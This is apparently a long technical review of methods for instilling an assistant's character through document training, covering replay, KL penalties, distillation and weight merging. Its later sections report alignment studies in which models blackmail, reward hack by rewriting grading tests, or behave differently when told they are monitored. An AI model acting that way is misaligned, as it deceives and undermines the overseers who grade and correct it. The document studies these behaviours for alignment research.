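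Training on Wikipedia alone lowered Qwen2's coding score from 60.0 to 29.5. With the chat data mixed in, the score was 58.7, and with the swapped predictions as well, it was 62.1. Across the six combinations of model and documents, mixing raised the average score by about 2 to 6 points over documents alone, and the swap added between 0.2 and 2 points more. Part of the effect may be superficial, because the benchmarks consist largely of questions and tasks, and a base model that has just been trained on billions of tokens of encyclopedia text may retain the relevant knowledge but fail to answer in the expected form.

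The comparison after chat training suggests that later chat training repairs most of the harm from reading documents alone, which favours the documents-first order. Mix-CPT gave the mixed models a short final stage in chat format, with 10,000 instructions and 10,000 preference pairs from the data they had already seen. The staged models trained on documents first and then went through ordinary chat training on the same two collections. The mixed models had higher average scores in five of the six cases, but the differences ranged from 0.5 points worse to 1.8 points better. The two rounds of testing used somewhat different benchmarks, so their results aren't exactly comparable.

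Factual questions were the exception, with the mixed models scoring 4 to 7 points higher in all six cases. Better storage of new facts, as in the biography experiments, can't explain this gain, because it was about as large when the documents were Python code or mathematics as when they were Wikipedia. The mixed models also went through a much lighter final chat stage, which may have made them forget less of what they already knew.

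### How early to start mixing

A developer who has decided to mix can do so at the end of pretraining or much sooner. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026) tested the effect of timing by pretraining models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on 128 billion tokens. Most of the tokens came from web text, but at some point in the run the researchers began to mix in code, mathematics, instructions or other specialized data. They then ran SFT on a small target dataset and measured forgetting as the loss on web text afterward.

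Their theory extends the one-step formula for forgetting to a whole stage of training. With $L_{old}$ for the web-text loss and $L_{new}$ for the loss on the SFT data, the total rise in the old loss has an upper limit:

$$\Delta L_{old} \le -\eta \sum_k \nabla L_{old}\cdot\nabla L_{new} + \eta\, c\,\left(L_{new}^{start} - L_{new}^{min}\right)$$

The sum totals the agreement or conflict between the two gradients over every step k, and c reflects the curvature of the old loss. The last bracket is how much learning remains when SFT begins. A model already trained on some of the new kind of data starts with a lower $L_{new}$, so SFT has less to change and less opportunity to raise the old loss.

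The experiments with mathematics fit this account well. In the 1-billion-parameter model, mixing mathematics into pretraining lowered the loss after SFT from 0.942 to 0.851 on maths problems and from 3.134 to 3.018 on web text, so the model learned more and forgot less. Mixing in code helped greatly with Python but hardly changed how much web text that model forgot. Data that didn't match the SFT stage helped little and occasionally made forgetting slightly worse.

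Liu and colleagues also compared mixing with a complete switch to specialized data late in pretraining. In the 160-million-parameter model, web-text loss after SFT on Python was 5.079 with mixed code, 5.254 with no code and 5.369 after a complete switch. The complete switch led to more forgetting than leaving out the code data, even though the switched model had trained on roughly twice as much code as the mixed one. However, mixing began after about 13 billion tokens and the switch after 83 billion, so some of the mixed model's advantage could be due to timing.

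Timing mattered a great deal. A mixture of 80% code gave the best results on code when the code entered early, but did much worse than a 10% mixture when it entered after 105 billion tokens. Raising the share couldn't make up for a late start. If the same holds for character, a developer who adds persona documents near the end of pretraining should keep plenty of general text alongside them.

Liu and colleagues mixed in FLAN, a public collection of tasks phrased as instructions, and found almost no effect on any of their four SFT datasets, including one of chat examples. This counts against the idea that a few demonstrations in the mixture prepare a model for chat training. But they measured only the new skill and the old web text, not how well the model kept the instruction data.

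### Protection that shows only later

Feng (2026) did measure that in *Learning to Remember*, a Carnegie Mellon University thesis, and added a third stage to the pipeline. He pretrained a small model on web text, trained it on a target dataset until it stopped improving, and then trained it on unrelated data. He varied how much of the target dataset the model saw during pretraining, a practice he calls early exposure.

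In the main experiment, the target was music in a text notation and the final stage was chemistry. Right after the music stage, early exposure made almost no difference, because every model had trained until it reached about the same loss. But the more music a model's pretraining data had included, the less music the model forgot during the chemistry stage. A developer who tested only at the end of the music stage would have concluded that early exposure wasn't worth the effort.

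The early-exposure models had also seen more music in total, and that alone could explain the result. So Feng ran another version in which every model saw each music token exactly once, either in pretraining or in the music stage. Moving music data into pretraining now made the models worse at music right after the music stage, but they still kept more of it through the chemistry stage. He concludes that it is best to split the music data between pretraining and the music stage.

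Feng also repeated the comparison with other sequences, two of which resemble character training. In one, the model learned music and then trained on FLAN's instructions, much as a model might learn about Osier from documents and then go through chat training. In the other, it learned the instructions first and music second, which is closer to adding documents to an assistant. Early exposure improved the trade-off between old and new skills in both, and the pattern held in models with 1 billion parameters.

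To explain the effect, Feng analyses a much simpler network with two linear layers. This network learns strong patterns first and may never learn weak ones.

1. Suppose the music data contain a pattern of strength β that appears nowhere else. With no music in pretraining its strength there is zero, so the network doesn't learn it. If music makes up a fraction α of pretraining, the strength is αβ, which can be enough even when α is small.
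2. The music stage can build on this pattern only if the network has already begun to learn it. A network without it has to fit the music by altering features that it also uses for other text.
3. Chemistry training overwrites those shared features. It doesn't touch the music-only pattern, because chemistry text never activates it.

In Osier's case, a few thousand columns scattered through pretraining might give the character some features of its own, which later training on conversations about recipes and tax forms would not change. But the theory depends on the later data not using those features. Chat training is unlikely to meet that condition, because Osier's rule is about how to respond to a request, and nearly every conversation in general chat data involves responding to one. Feng acknowledges that he tested only clearly different domains, and that it is unclear what happens when the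 earlier and later data are similar or in conflict.

*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026), a conference paper, presents the same experiments and theory. *Mix Early, Forget Less* also reports that including a few percent of relevant data in pretraining slows later forgetting, but its description is so similar that it may not be independent evidence.

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), a post by DatologyAI, which sells help with training data, also supports mixing. The company's researchers pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens and mixed in small collections of music, chemistry or mathematical proofs. After fine-tuning on the same collections, these models had learned more of the domain and forgotten less general text than ordinary models. They did better even without replay than ordinary models did with 10% replay during fine-tuning,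 so early mixing seems to provide a benefit that replay doesn't. The improvements in domain loss were small, at 0.8% to 2%, and this work isn't entirely independent either, because Feng's adviser co-authored the underlying research.

### What mixing costs and leaves undone

Demonstrations take up part of the training budget. If half the tokens in Osier's run are demonstrations, the developer must either double the length of the run or train on half as many documents. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the mixing. Mix-CPT protected general skills with 90 million tokens of chat data next to as many as 4 billion tokens of documents, which is a small addition. Allen-Zhu and Li got their storage effect from a run in which questions far outnumbered biographies, so a developer who wanted the same effect might need many more demonstrations. Good demonstrations are also scarce. Repeating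 a small set throughout a long run eventually leads to overfitting, and *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), the paper behind DatologyAI's post, fits formulas to predict when that begins. Holding some demonstrations back from the final stage also has a downside, as Feng's fixed-budget experiment showed.

A mixed run is also harder to revise. With separate stages, a developer who wants to change only the demonstrations can restart from the checkpoint saved after training on the documents. A mixed run produces no such checkpoint, so correcting either kind of data means repeating the whole run.

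Mixing rarely replaces the final chat stage, and in practice it mostly prepares a model for it. The Mix-CPT models still needed SFT and preference training, and their mixed run had no chat template. Feng and DatologyAI both train on the target data again after the mixed stage. RL also has to come late, because a model can't get useful scores before it can answer. So the claim that both kinds of data are always present holds only until the final stage begins, unless the developer keeps adding documents there too.

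The largest gap in the evidence is that all of these studies concern facts, domains or general skills. A question about someone's employer has one right answer, and nothing else in the data competes with it. To follow Osier's rule, the model has to override a strong habit of doing what the user asks, in a conversation that never mentions the rule. A developer could adapt the biography design to test this by writing documents about twenty of Osier's rules, mixing in demonstrations of ten of them, and checking whether the model follows the other ten more often than when the same demonstrations come later. Baines and colleagues' results suggest that the undemonstrated rules would be harder to teach whether the demonstrations are mixed in or come later.

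## The case for adding documents to a finished assistant and protecting its skills

A developer who downloads a finished open model usually gets little more than the weights. Even a developer with enough money to repeat the post-training may lack the chat data and graders, which the company that trained the model often keeps private. *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), from Thinking Machines, which offers model training as a service, makes this point about assistants for internal company use.

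Adding documents at the end is quick by comparison. If some of Osier's magazine columns make it sound smug, the developer can rewrite them, go back to the saved assistant and train again on perhaps 20 million tokens. The documents also come last, so no later round of chat training weakens what the model learned from them. Some research teams do this with far more text. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026), for example, trains Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a finished assistant, on up to 700 million tokens of synthetic data, with 10% web text as replay.

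The drawback is the damage to the assistant's skills. Supporters think a developer can prevent most of that damage, or repair it afterwards, for much less than a new round of post-training.

### What the documents damage

After Apollo Research trains finished models on documents, the models sometimes produce gibberish. Usually, a normal answer continues past its end into random tokens or text that looks like another document. This could happen in anywhere from 2% to 10% of gpt-oss-120b's outputs, but Kimi K2.5, another open model, hardly ever did it.

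Apollo suspected that the models were unlearning the end-of-response token. But adding the token to the end of every document didn't solve the problem, possibly because this trains the model to produce the token at the end of an article, which is a different context from the end of an assistant's reply. Apollo found other measures that worked, but leaves them out of its current experiments to study the effect of the documents alone.

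Another Apollo experiment did more damage. Its models could often recall the new facts when asked, but didn't use them during a task. To strengthen the connection between the facts and the tasks, Apollo put the prompts from its tests at the start of the training documents. This helped with some models, but others began to produce text like that in pretraining data and became much worse chat assistants. That isn't too surprising, since they had been trained on examples in which an article followed a user's request.

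Apollo measured general skills only after a reader asked about them, and found that scores fell on IFEval and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Google DeepMind's team also ran into severe regressions in its work on Gemini, described in *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*.

Researchers can sometimes tolerate this. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) trains gpt-oss-120b on about 20 million tokens of documents about the coding styles that graders, users and others prefer, then tests whose preference the model follows. It discards any run in which the model fails to stop or gives no valid solution. Osier's developer can't discard replies to customers, so if Osier handled 1,000 requests a day and 5% of its replies ran on, customers would get about 50 broken replies daily.

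### Holding the model to its own earlier answers

InstructReplay, the method that Shi and colleagues propose, prevents damage by having the assistant write its own replay data. It works as follows:

1. Before any new training, the assistant answers 9,600 general instructions once each, in its usual chat template. A fifth of them test instruction following, and the rest are academic, mathematical, coding and translation tasks in equal numbers. Each answer can have at most 512 tokens.
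2. The developer saves these answers and keeps a frozen copy of the assistant.
3. Each training step then uses 32 examples of the new material and 32 saved answers. At every token of a saved answer, the program compares the current model's predictions with the frozen copy's and penalizes the difference.

The total loss is

$$L = L_D + \lambda L_R, \qquad \lambda = 0.25$$

Here $L_D$ is the ordinary loss on the new answers. $L_R$ is the average, over the tokens of each saved answer, of a quantity called the KL divergence:

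$$D_{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_v p_0(v)\,\log\frac{p_0(v)}{p_\theta(v)}$$

The sum covers every token v in the vocabulary, $p_0$ is the frozen copy's probability for that token, and $p_\theta$ is the current model's. If the two sets of predictions match, the divergence is zero.

In the earlier example, training on magazine columns lowers Osier's probability for the end-of-response token from 0.95 to 0.60. If all other tokens count as a single alternative, the divergence is 0.95 × log(0.95/0.60) + 0.05 × log(0.05/0.40), or about 0.33. The gradient with respect to the model's raw score for a token is $p_\theta - p_0$, which is −0.35 for the end-of-response token. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises that score until the two models' probabilities match again.

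Shi and colleagues also show mathematically why the penalty protects only the replayed contexts. If δ is a small change in the weights since training began, the penalty is approximately

$$L_R \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H_R\,\delta$$

The matrix $H_R$ depends only on how the weights affect predictions at the replayed positions. A change that doesn't alter those predictions incurs no penalty, even if it ruins the model's behaviour elsewhere. The developer therefore has to replay the kinds of context in which people will use the assistant.

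The team tested the method on three small models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini. It taught each model facts from two domains, one covering energy and engineering and the other drawn from biomedical articles published between May and August 2026, after all three models were released. For each domain, the team trained the models on 9,600 questions with short answers, then tested them on 512 newly worded questions about the same facts. The general tests were IFEval, MMLU, MATH-500 (mathematics problems), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and HumanEval+ (coding).

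Without replay, forgetting averaged 28.1 points across the six combinations of model and domain. SmolLM3's score on the biomedical questions rose 21 points, but its IFEval score fell from 71% to 9%. The answers in the new training data averaged about 30 tokens, compared with about 340 for the models' own answers to general instructions, and the models learned to be brief as well as learning the facts. Their median response to an IFEval prompt shrank from 190 words to 20. Asked for an all-lowercase letter urging a friend to vote, SmolLM3 wrote a single sentence that began with a capital letter.

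IFEval pass rates fell by 55 points or more on instructions about formats, required openings and endings, and combinations of constraints, compared with 11 points on instructions about length.

InstructReplay reduced average forgetting to 2.4 points, and its acquisition was 15.5 points, compared with 15.2 for ordinary training. It beat all seven alternative methods on acquisition minus forgetting in all six settings, but its lead over the best alternative in the three energy and engineering settings could be due to chance. LoRA, which many developers use in the hope of limiting damage, did poorly, with 5.1 points of acquisition and 13.7 of forgetting.

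The method also takes little compute. Each biomedical training run took at most 2.22 GPU-hours, and a developer can reuse the saved answers for every later update of the same assistant.

### Why the context and the author both matter

Shi and colleagues ran controls in which they changed what the model replayed. The figures are averages over the six settings:

| Replay material | Change in IFEval | Forgetting | Acquisition |
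|---|---|---|---|
| None | −44.9 | 28.1 | 15.2 |
| The new domain answers, with the KL penalty | −43.3 | 20.6 | 14.0 |
| Text the model wrote without a prompt, with the KL penalty | −14.2 | 9.2 | 15.6 |
| Answers from the instruction dataset, as ordinary training text | −7.4 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| The model's own answers, as ordinary training text | −4.0 | 3.1 | 15.0 |
| The model's own answers, with the KL penalty (InstructReplay) | −2.6 | 2.4 | 15.5 |

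Acquisition hardly changes from row to row, so the models didn't have to give up much learning to keep their skills. The penalty did little when the team applied it to the new domain answers, which are the contexts the training is meant to change. It did much better on unprompted text, which the model writes outside the chat template, starting from the special token that marks the beginning of a text. This control used the same number of response tokens as InstructReplay, but IFEval still fell by 14 points.

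The models also forgot more than twice as much when they trained on the answers supplied with the instruction dataset as when they trained in the same way on their own answers to the same prompts. With the supplied answers, SmolLM3 lost 18 and 12 points on MMLU in its two domains, by far the largest MMLU losses in the study. Shi and colleagues think fitting answers in a different style moves the model away from its original behaviour in an additional direction.

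The experiments in *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* support this explanation. The researchers trained models on other models' replies to everyday chat prompts, and this often lowered their scores on general tests. They tentatively conclude that the training forces a model into a style of reasoning that it uses badly. The damage seems shallow, because a little training in the original style, on data unrelated to the tests, recovered most of the lost performance.

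A developer with a public instruction dataset should therefore probably keep the prompts and have the assistant write new answers.

It is less clear how well InstructReplay would protect an assistant from persona documents, because Shi and colleagues taught facts only through question-answer pairs. Their models were trained on short replies in the assistant's own turns, so they learned to stop too early. Apollo's document-trained models sometimes didn't stop at all. Saved answers should help with this too, if they include the end-of-response token. An answer cut off at the 512-token limit doesn't contain that token, so Osier's developer should make sure most saved answers are complete.

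The tests also favour replay somewhat, because they measure the same kinds of skill that the models replayed. Shi and colleagues acknowledge they don't know whether the protection extends to skills missing from the replay data, such as safe behaviour or work with long texts. Tool calls weren't one of the five categories either, so Osier's developer would have to add prompts that involve the file system. The three models were small, and each run lasted only 300 steps.

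### Replay without prompts

When a model generates text without a prompt, nobody has to decide which prompts represent everything it can do. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue for using such text in *Forgetting in Language Models*. They note that a finished assistant may not be able to write realistic user prompts, because chat training usually leaves the user's words out of the loss, but it can still write text like its pretraining data. When they gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the token that marks the start of a text, its first samples were the title of a medical trial, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code.

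The first test of self-generated replay used a tiny model that learned addition, digit reversal, sorting and another kind of addition in sequence. With ordinary training, the model forgot the earlier tasks each time it learned a new one. When it also trained on its own samples of the old tasks, it forgot nothing. A larger model, with 205 million parameters, learned from web text and then from mathematics. Replaying self-generated text protected its old skills about as well as replaying the real pretraining data.

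They then trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Llama's pretraining data isn't public, so they compared replaying the model's own unprompted samples with replaying a substitute, the pretraining data of OLMo 3, an open model. Both kinds of replay almost eliminated forgetting when used with the KL penalty, but ordinary next-token training on the OLMo data made the model forget more than it did without replay.

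A likely explanation is that next-token training gives the model a second new task. Suppose an OLMo text mentions a festival in Ghent, and the original Llama gave "Ghent" a probability of 0.02 at that point. Next-token training pushes the probability towards 1, so the model starts to learn OLMo's texts as well as Verilog. The KL penalty keeps the probability near 0.02, because it uses the text only to compare the trained model's predictions with the original's. Mixing someone else's pretraining data into Osier's documents could therefore do harm unless the loss also penalizes differences from the original assistant.

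Shi and colleagues' findings seem to conflict with the success of unprompted samples because the two teams measured different things. Marek and colleagues used MMLU and two other multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, unprompted replay also kept MMLU within a point of its starting value on average, but IFEval fell by 14 points. Shi and colleagues used their own training settings, so they didn't test the full method of Marek and colleagues. Still, the results suggest that unprompted text mainly protects knowledge, and that an assistant also needs replay in chat format.

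Marek and colleagues also found that replay can fail when a model has little spare capacity, which happens when a very small model is pretrained for a very long time. Their model of 6 million parameters, trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, couldn't improve at Spanish without getting worse at English, even with replay. Models with more spare capacity could improve at Spanish while maintaining their English.

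Limited storage capacity is unlikely to be the main problem for persona documents. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so an assistant with 8 billion parameters could hold at least 16 billion bits. If each of 20 million document tokens carried 5 bits of new information, the documents would need 100 million bits, or about 0.6% of that capacity. Most persona documents repeat the same few traits, so the real figure should be lower.

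Developers can also limit forgetting by lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. A lower rate reduced forgetting with and without replay, but the model needed proportionally more steps to learn the same amount. With replay, Marek and colleagues could train at a high rate without much forgetting, which saved time.

### An assistant that reads company documents

Thinking Machines ran an experiment much closer to Osier's situation. The company wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents and could still follow instructions. It started from Qwen3-8B, a finished assistant. It used questions about the documents to measure knowledge and IFEval to measure chat skill.

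Qwen3's pretraining data wasn't available for replay. The team therefore took prompts from Tulu 3, a public collection of chat and instruction data, and had Qwen3-8B write new answers to them. Then it trained the model on different mixtures of documents and these answers:

| Model | Questions about the documents | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents alone | 43% | 45% |
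| After training on 70% documents and 30% chat answers | 36% | 79% |
| The same mixture, followed by on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

When Thinking Machines trained a model on documents alone, its IFEval score fell by 40 points. Making chat answers 30% of the mixture prevented 34 points of that loss but lowered the score for knowledge of the documents by 7 points. The smaller IFEval loss fits Shi and colleagues' account of replay, here with documents as the new material. In their experiments, however, replay hardly lowered the knowledge score. They added replay to the same amount of new material, whereas Thinking Machines replaced some of the documents with chat answers.

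No mixture kept the original IFEval score. Even training on only chat answers lowered it, which is odd because the model had written those answers itself. In a separate test, Thinking Machines trained the larger Qwen3-32B on its own answers, and its IFEval score again fell at every practical learning rate.

The company's explanation is that a finite sample never matches the model's probabilities exactly. Suppose Osier still gives the end-of-response token its original probability of 0.95. That token appears in 95% of sampled answers, and training then raises its score in proportion to 0.05. A different token appears in the other 5%, and training then lowers the end-of-response token's score in proportion to 0.95. These changes cancel on average but not within each batch, so the model drifts. The saved answers then no longer match what the model would write, and further training on them may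 not reverse the drift. A KL penalty on the full predictions avoids this noise at the start, because its gradient is zero while the two models agree.

Thinking Machines also found that Qwen3-8B's own answers preserved its chat skills better than answers from Qwen3-32B, so a stronger model's answers are evidently not always better for replay. LoRA didn't prevent forgetting here either, since the model learned less from the documents and still lost some of its ability to follow instructions.

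### Repairing the assistant afterwards

The last row of the table shows what happened when Thinking Machines tried to repair the damage. On-policy distillation means training a model on its own sampled answers, with a teacher model scoring every token. Here the teacher was the original Qwen3-8B, so the repair needed neither a stronger model nor a grader. The damaged model, called the student, wrote replies to Tulu 3 prompts. The teacher then calculated how likely it would have been to write each token in the same place. The reward for a token $y_t$ is

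$$r_t = \log p_{teacher}(y_t \mid y_{<t}) - \log p_{student}(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

and training makes tokens with a higher reward more likely. Averaged over the student's own writing, the negative of this reward is again a KL divergence, with the two models in the opposite order from InstructReplay's.

On-policy distillation is well suited to correcting replies that run on, because the student produces the run-on text itself and the teacher corrects it there. Suppose the damaged Osier finishes an answer about invoices and then, with probability 0.2, starts a new sentence as if it were writing a magazine column. If the original assistant would have done this with probability 0.002, the reward is log(0.002/0.2), or about −4.6, and training makes that continuation much less likely. Complete answers saved from the original assistant contain no examples of what to do after running on, because that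 assistant stopped in time.

The repair raised IFEval from 79% to 83%, two points below the original score. Knowledge of the documents also rose, from 36% to 41%, although the prompts were unrelated to the company. Thinking Machines considers this a transfer from chat skill to knowledge. The model may simply have become better at answering questions with knowledge it had already stored.

The result is encouraging, but replay had already recovered 34 IFEval points, and distillation added only 4. Thinking Machines reports no attempt to repair the model that had trained on documents alone and scored 45%, which would have been a harder test. On-policy distillation can only score the student's own samples, so a skill that never appears in them gets no practice. A model that still makes a correct tool call in one reply out of five would be easier to repair than one that never does.

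On-policy distillation can take much less compute than repeating RL. Thinking Machines cites figures from the Qwen3 team, which used 17,920 GPU-hours of RL to reach 67.6% on a mathematics competition test. From the same starting point, on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours. These figures suggest that detailed feedback on every token makes training far more efficient, though they come from mathematics and not from repairing an assistant. Thinking Machines proposes training the model on new documents, then restoring its chat skills by distilling from an earlier copy of it, and repeating both steps whenever the documents change.

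### When protection also preserves the old character

Replay and distillation both work by pulling the model back towards the original assistant. This is safe when the new material consists of facts, because learning about a new enzyme shouldn't change how a model writes a letter. But a character is supposed to change how the model behaves in conversation, and the original assistant doesn't have that character.

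Suppose one of the replay prompts asks the assistant to delete last year's invoices. The original Osier deletes them at once, and the developer saves this reply. Training on that reply teaches the opposite of the behavior described in the magazine columns. Distillation from the original has the same problem. If the new Osier begins by listing the files with probability 0.7 and the original does so with probability 0.02, the reward for beginning that way is about −3.6, which penalizes the new Osier for following its rule.

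The developer could remove the prompts the rule applies to and keep those about translation, mathematics and output formats. This should work fairly well for a narrow rule about deletion. It would work less well for honesty or patience, because they matter in almost every conversation and removing every relevant prompt would leave little to replay.

The developer could also put a description of Osier's character in the original assistant's instructions while it writes the replay answers, then leave that description out during training. Google DeepMind's team produced its trait demonstrations in much the same way. The answers would then keep the assistant's style while showing the new character. But this turns the replay data into demonstrations, so the developer would no longer be relying on the documents alone to teach the character.

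The knowledge tests in these experiments can't show how serious the problem is. Shi and colleagues and Thinking Machines both measured whether models could answer questions about new material, but neither tested whether a new character changed what the model did. A model can learn to answer such questions while its behavior changes much less. In early experiments for *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gpt-oss-120b reliably stated the intended beliefs when asked directly after document training, but the beliefs often didn't come up during tasks. The researchers changed the training recipe to make the beliefs more prominent, partly by leaving out ordinary pretraining text, but recall remained low in some coding environments.

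### Adding the assistant's weights back

A developer who has both the finished assistant and its base model can try to combine documents and chat skills by arithmetic. Write $\theta_B$ for the weights of the base model and $\theta_A$ for those of the assistant. The difference $\theta_A - \theta_B$ contains everything that post-training changed. The developer trains the base model on the persona documents, which gives weights $\theta_D$, and then adds the difference:

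$$\theta_{new} = \theta_D + (\theta_A - \theta_B)$$

If a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.62 in the assistant and 0.47 after document training, its new value is 0.47 + (0.62 − 0.50) = 0.59. The program does this for every weight, without further training. Rearranging the formula gives $\theta_A + (\theta_D - \theta_B)$, so the method is equivalent to taking the finished assistant's weights and adding the changes made by document training.

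This could do less damage than training the assistant on the documents directly. Chat training may have made the assistant worse at predicting ordinary articles. If so, training it on articles would partly reverse the chat training. The base model is already good at continuing articles, so more of the change in its weights should come from learning about Osier.

The sum is only an approximation, though, because post-training and document training each assumed that the other hadn't happened. Let $d = \theta_D - \theta_B$ be the change from the documents. The assistant's loss on chat data, $L_{chat}$, then changes by roughly

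$$\Delta L_{chat} \approx \nabla L_{chat} \cdot d + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d^{\top} H\,d$$

where H is the curvature of the chat loss at the assistant's weights. If post-training has brought the assistant close to a minimum of that loss, the first term is small and the second dominates. Doubling the change from the documents would then make the damage about four times as large. The method should therefore be safer for a short run on a few thousand columns than for a corpus of hundreds of millions of tokens. A low chat loss also wouldn't guarantee that the documents still had their effect, since post-training may have altered the parts of the network that use what the documents taught.

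Weight arithmetic doesn't avoid the problem of the old character either. The difference between the assistant and its base model includes the habit of doing what the user asks without delay, so adding that difference restores the habit along with the end-of-response token and the tool calls. The developer would still have to check whether the combined Osier asks before it deletes.

Apollo tried a related calculation on a model's predictions. It took the raw scores of a document-trained model and added a multiple of the difference between those scores and the original model's. The team hoped that, with its effect amplified, a very small amount of document training would be enough, which would also have left less damage to repair. The amplification had an effect, but the benefit over slightly longer training was too small to justify running two models at once. Adding weights produces a single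 model, so it doesn't have this problem.

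## Does later training remove the character the documents taught?

Training on documents first is only worthwhile if the character lasts through the training that follows. Later training can weaken it through passive forgetting or through overwriting, and some experiments that seem to disagree tested different mechanisms.

Passive forgetting is a side effect of training on unrelated data, such as chats about recipes and tax forms. Overwriting happens when the later data teach something incompatible with the documents. If a few of the later demonstrations show Osier deleting invoices at once, the model can lower its loss on them only by breaking the rule the documents taught. Replaying some of the documents should help against forgetting, but a developer who finds overwriting would do better to correct the demonstrations.

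### After general chat training

The best evidence that a character can last comes from chat training that neither supports nor contradicts the documents. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch and varied the texts about AI in the training data. In one version, about 1% of the tokens came from synthetic articles, stories and lectures in which an AI faces a temptation and behaves well. The models then answered 4,174 questions, each describing such a situation and offering a good and a bad action. The team had written documents about the situations in 2,671 of these questions, but not the rest.

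Before any chat training, an ordinary model chose the bad action on 45% of the questions the documents covered, while the model trained on good examples chose it on 9%. On questions the documents didn't cover, the rates were 40% and 6%, so the model trained on good examples hadn't just memorized the answers.

All the models then went through the same SFT on 2.15 million conversations, followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. When the prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose the bad action on 9% of the covered questions, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Without that instruction, the model with good examples chose it on 13.2%, slightly more often than before chat training. Tice and colleagues suspect that the safety examples in the chat data were a poor match for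 the test, because they mostly concern toxic or dangerous requests, while the test covers deception and power-seeking.

The documents didn't need to be present throughout pretraining. Another model trained on 500 million tokens of them at the end of base training, along with 500 million tokens of replay. It saw about a tenth as much synthetic text, yet after chat training it chose the bad action on 15.2% of the questions.

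The test made it fairly easy for the effect to last, because choosing between two listed actions is much simpler than noticing a temptation in the middle of a task. The SFT data also included multiple-choice questions in chat format, which would have helped the models keep this skill. Pretraining is so expensive that the team could train each version only once.

Another group of researchers ran a more demanding test on Nemotron-3-Super, a 120-billion-parameter base model from NVIDIA. They midtrained it on documents about Anthropic's constitution, drawn from a corpus of 394 million tokens and mixed evenly with general text. They also trained a control model on the general text alone. They tested both kinds of model after midtraining, after SFT, and after further fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, which were unrelated to the constitution.

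In a blackmail scenario, the models trained on constitutional documents blackmailed less often than the control at all three stages, by 18.5, 18.7 and 17.5 percentage points. They also continued to do better than the control on safety questions unlike those in the documents. SFT made every model more likely to blackmail, so the documents limited this harm but did not prevent it.

Other advantages disappeared after SFT. Right after midtraining, the constitutional models held their position better when a user pushed back over two turns, resolved conflicts between values better, and behaved more consistently whether or not the prompt said they were being monitored. If Osier followed the same pattern, it would still ask before deleting in an ordinary conversation but would give in when a user insisted. The post-training was small and included no DPO or RL, and no comparison model learned the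 same content from demonstrations.

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, Anthropic) reports a weaker effect. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as rewriting the tests that grade a program. One set of documents described Claude as always reward hacking when it can, and another described it as never doing so. Neither set showed any examples of reward hacking.

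The documents changed behaviour at first. On tasks that tempted the model to cheat, a small Claude base model cheated in 4.1% of its responses. The rate was 7.2% after training on documents about a cheating Claude and 2.9% after training on documents about an honest one. Hu and colleagues then trained the models on conversations resembling Anthropic's production data. After this, the honest documents no longer reduced cheating, and the cheating documents increased it only slightly, perhaps by chance. Attempts to overwrite the grading tests, which had already been rare, fell to zero or nearly zero.

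Much of this is probably overwriting, because production chat data teach a model to be honest and useful, which contradicts documents about a cheating Claude. The same data are consistent with the documents about an honest Claude, so those documents may have added little to what the chat data teach.

### When the demonstrations fit more than one motive

Demonstrations often don't show the reason for an action. If Osier asks before it deletes a 40-gigabyte folder, it may be following its rule, or it may only be careful with large folders. Documents could determine which reason the model learns.

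Baines and colleagues built their ship-dispatch task to test this. An AI clerk reads a list of trading runs and available crews and assigns a crew to each run, either by the charter or by profit. Under the charter, a crew qualifies if its skill is at least as high as the run's difficulty, it has completed fewer than three runs that week, and it has any specialty the run requires. The run goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest runs that year. Ties go to the crew that has waited longest since its last run, then to the one with the most deferrals that quarter, and finally to the one with the lowest registry rank. Price is not a factor under the charter, but a clerk that cares only about profit picks the crew with the lowest total quote.

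One demonstration offers five crews for a five-day run that needs three sailors and has a difficulty of 4. Only a crew called Kest, with a skill of 5, qualifies. Kest charges a starting fee of 40 coins, 20 per sailor per day and 65 for its specialty, for a total of 40 + 20 × 3 × 5 + 65 = 405 coins. It is also the cheapest, since the next crew charges 510, so both motives lead to Kest and the example is ambiguous. If Kest's daily rate were 30 coins per sailor, its total would be 555, and a profit-seeking clerk would choose the 510-coin crew.

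The training had three stages:

1. Base models trained on documents about clerks who follow the charter or on documents about clerks who maximize profit, in both cases mixed with an equal amount of general text. A control trained on general text only.
2. Every model went through SFT on 100 million tokens of general chat data.
3. Every model then trained on 8,192 dispatch demonstrations. In the basic version, all of them were ambiguous.

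The test used new cases in which the charter and profit lead to different crews. The largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, is an open model with about 110 billion parameters. It trained on 190 million tokens of documents (47.5 million tokens, repeated four times). After the charter documents it followed the charter in 90% of cases, and after the profit documents it chose the cheapest crew in 92%. The control followed the charter in 37%. The documents' effect persisted through the general chat training and determined how the model chose where the demonstrations left the choice open.

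Charter documents raised the rate of following the charter from 43% to 75% in Gemma 3 27B and from 22% to 65% in Gemma 3 12B, both open models from Google. They had no visible effect on the 4-billion-parameter version at any amount tested. Increasing the documents for GLM-4.5-Air to a billion tokens brought no improvement, and the model followed the charter in 89% of cases.

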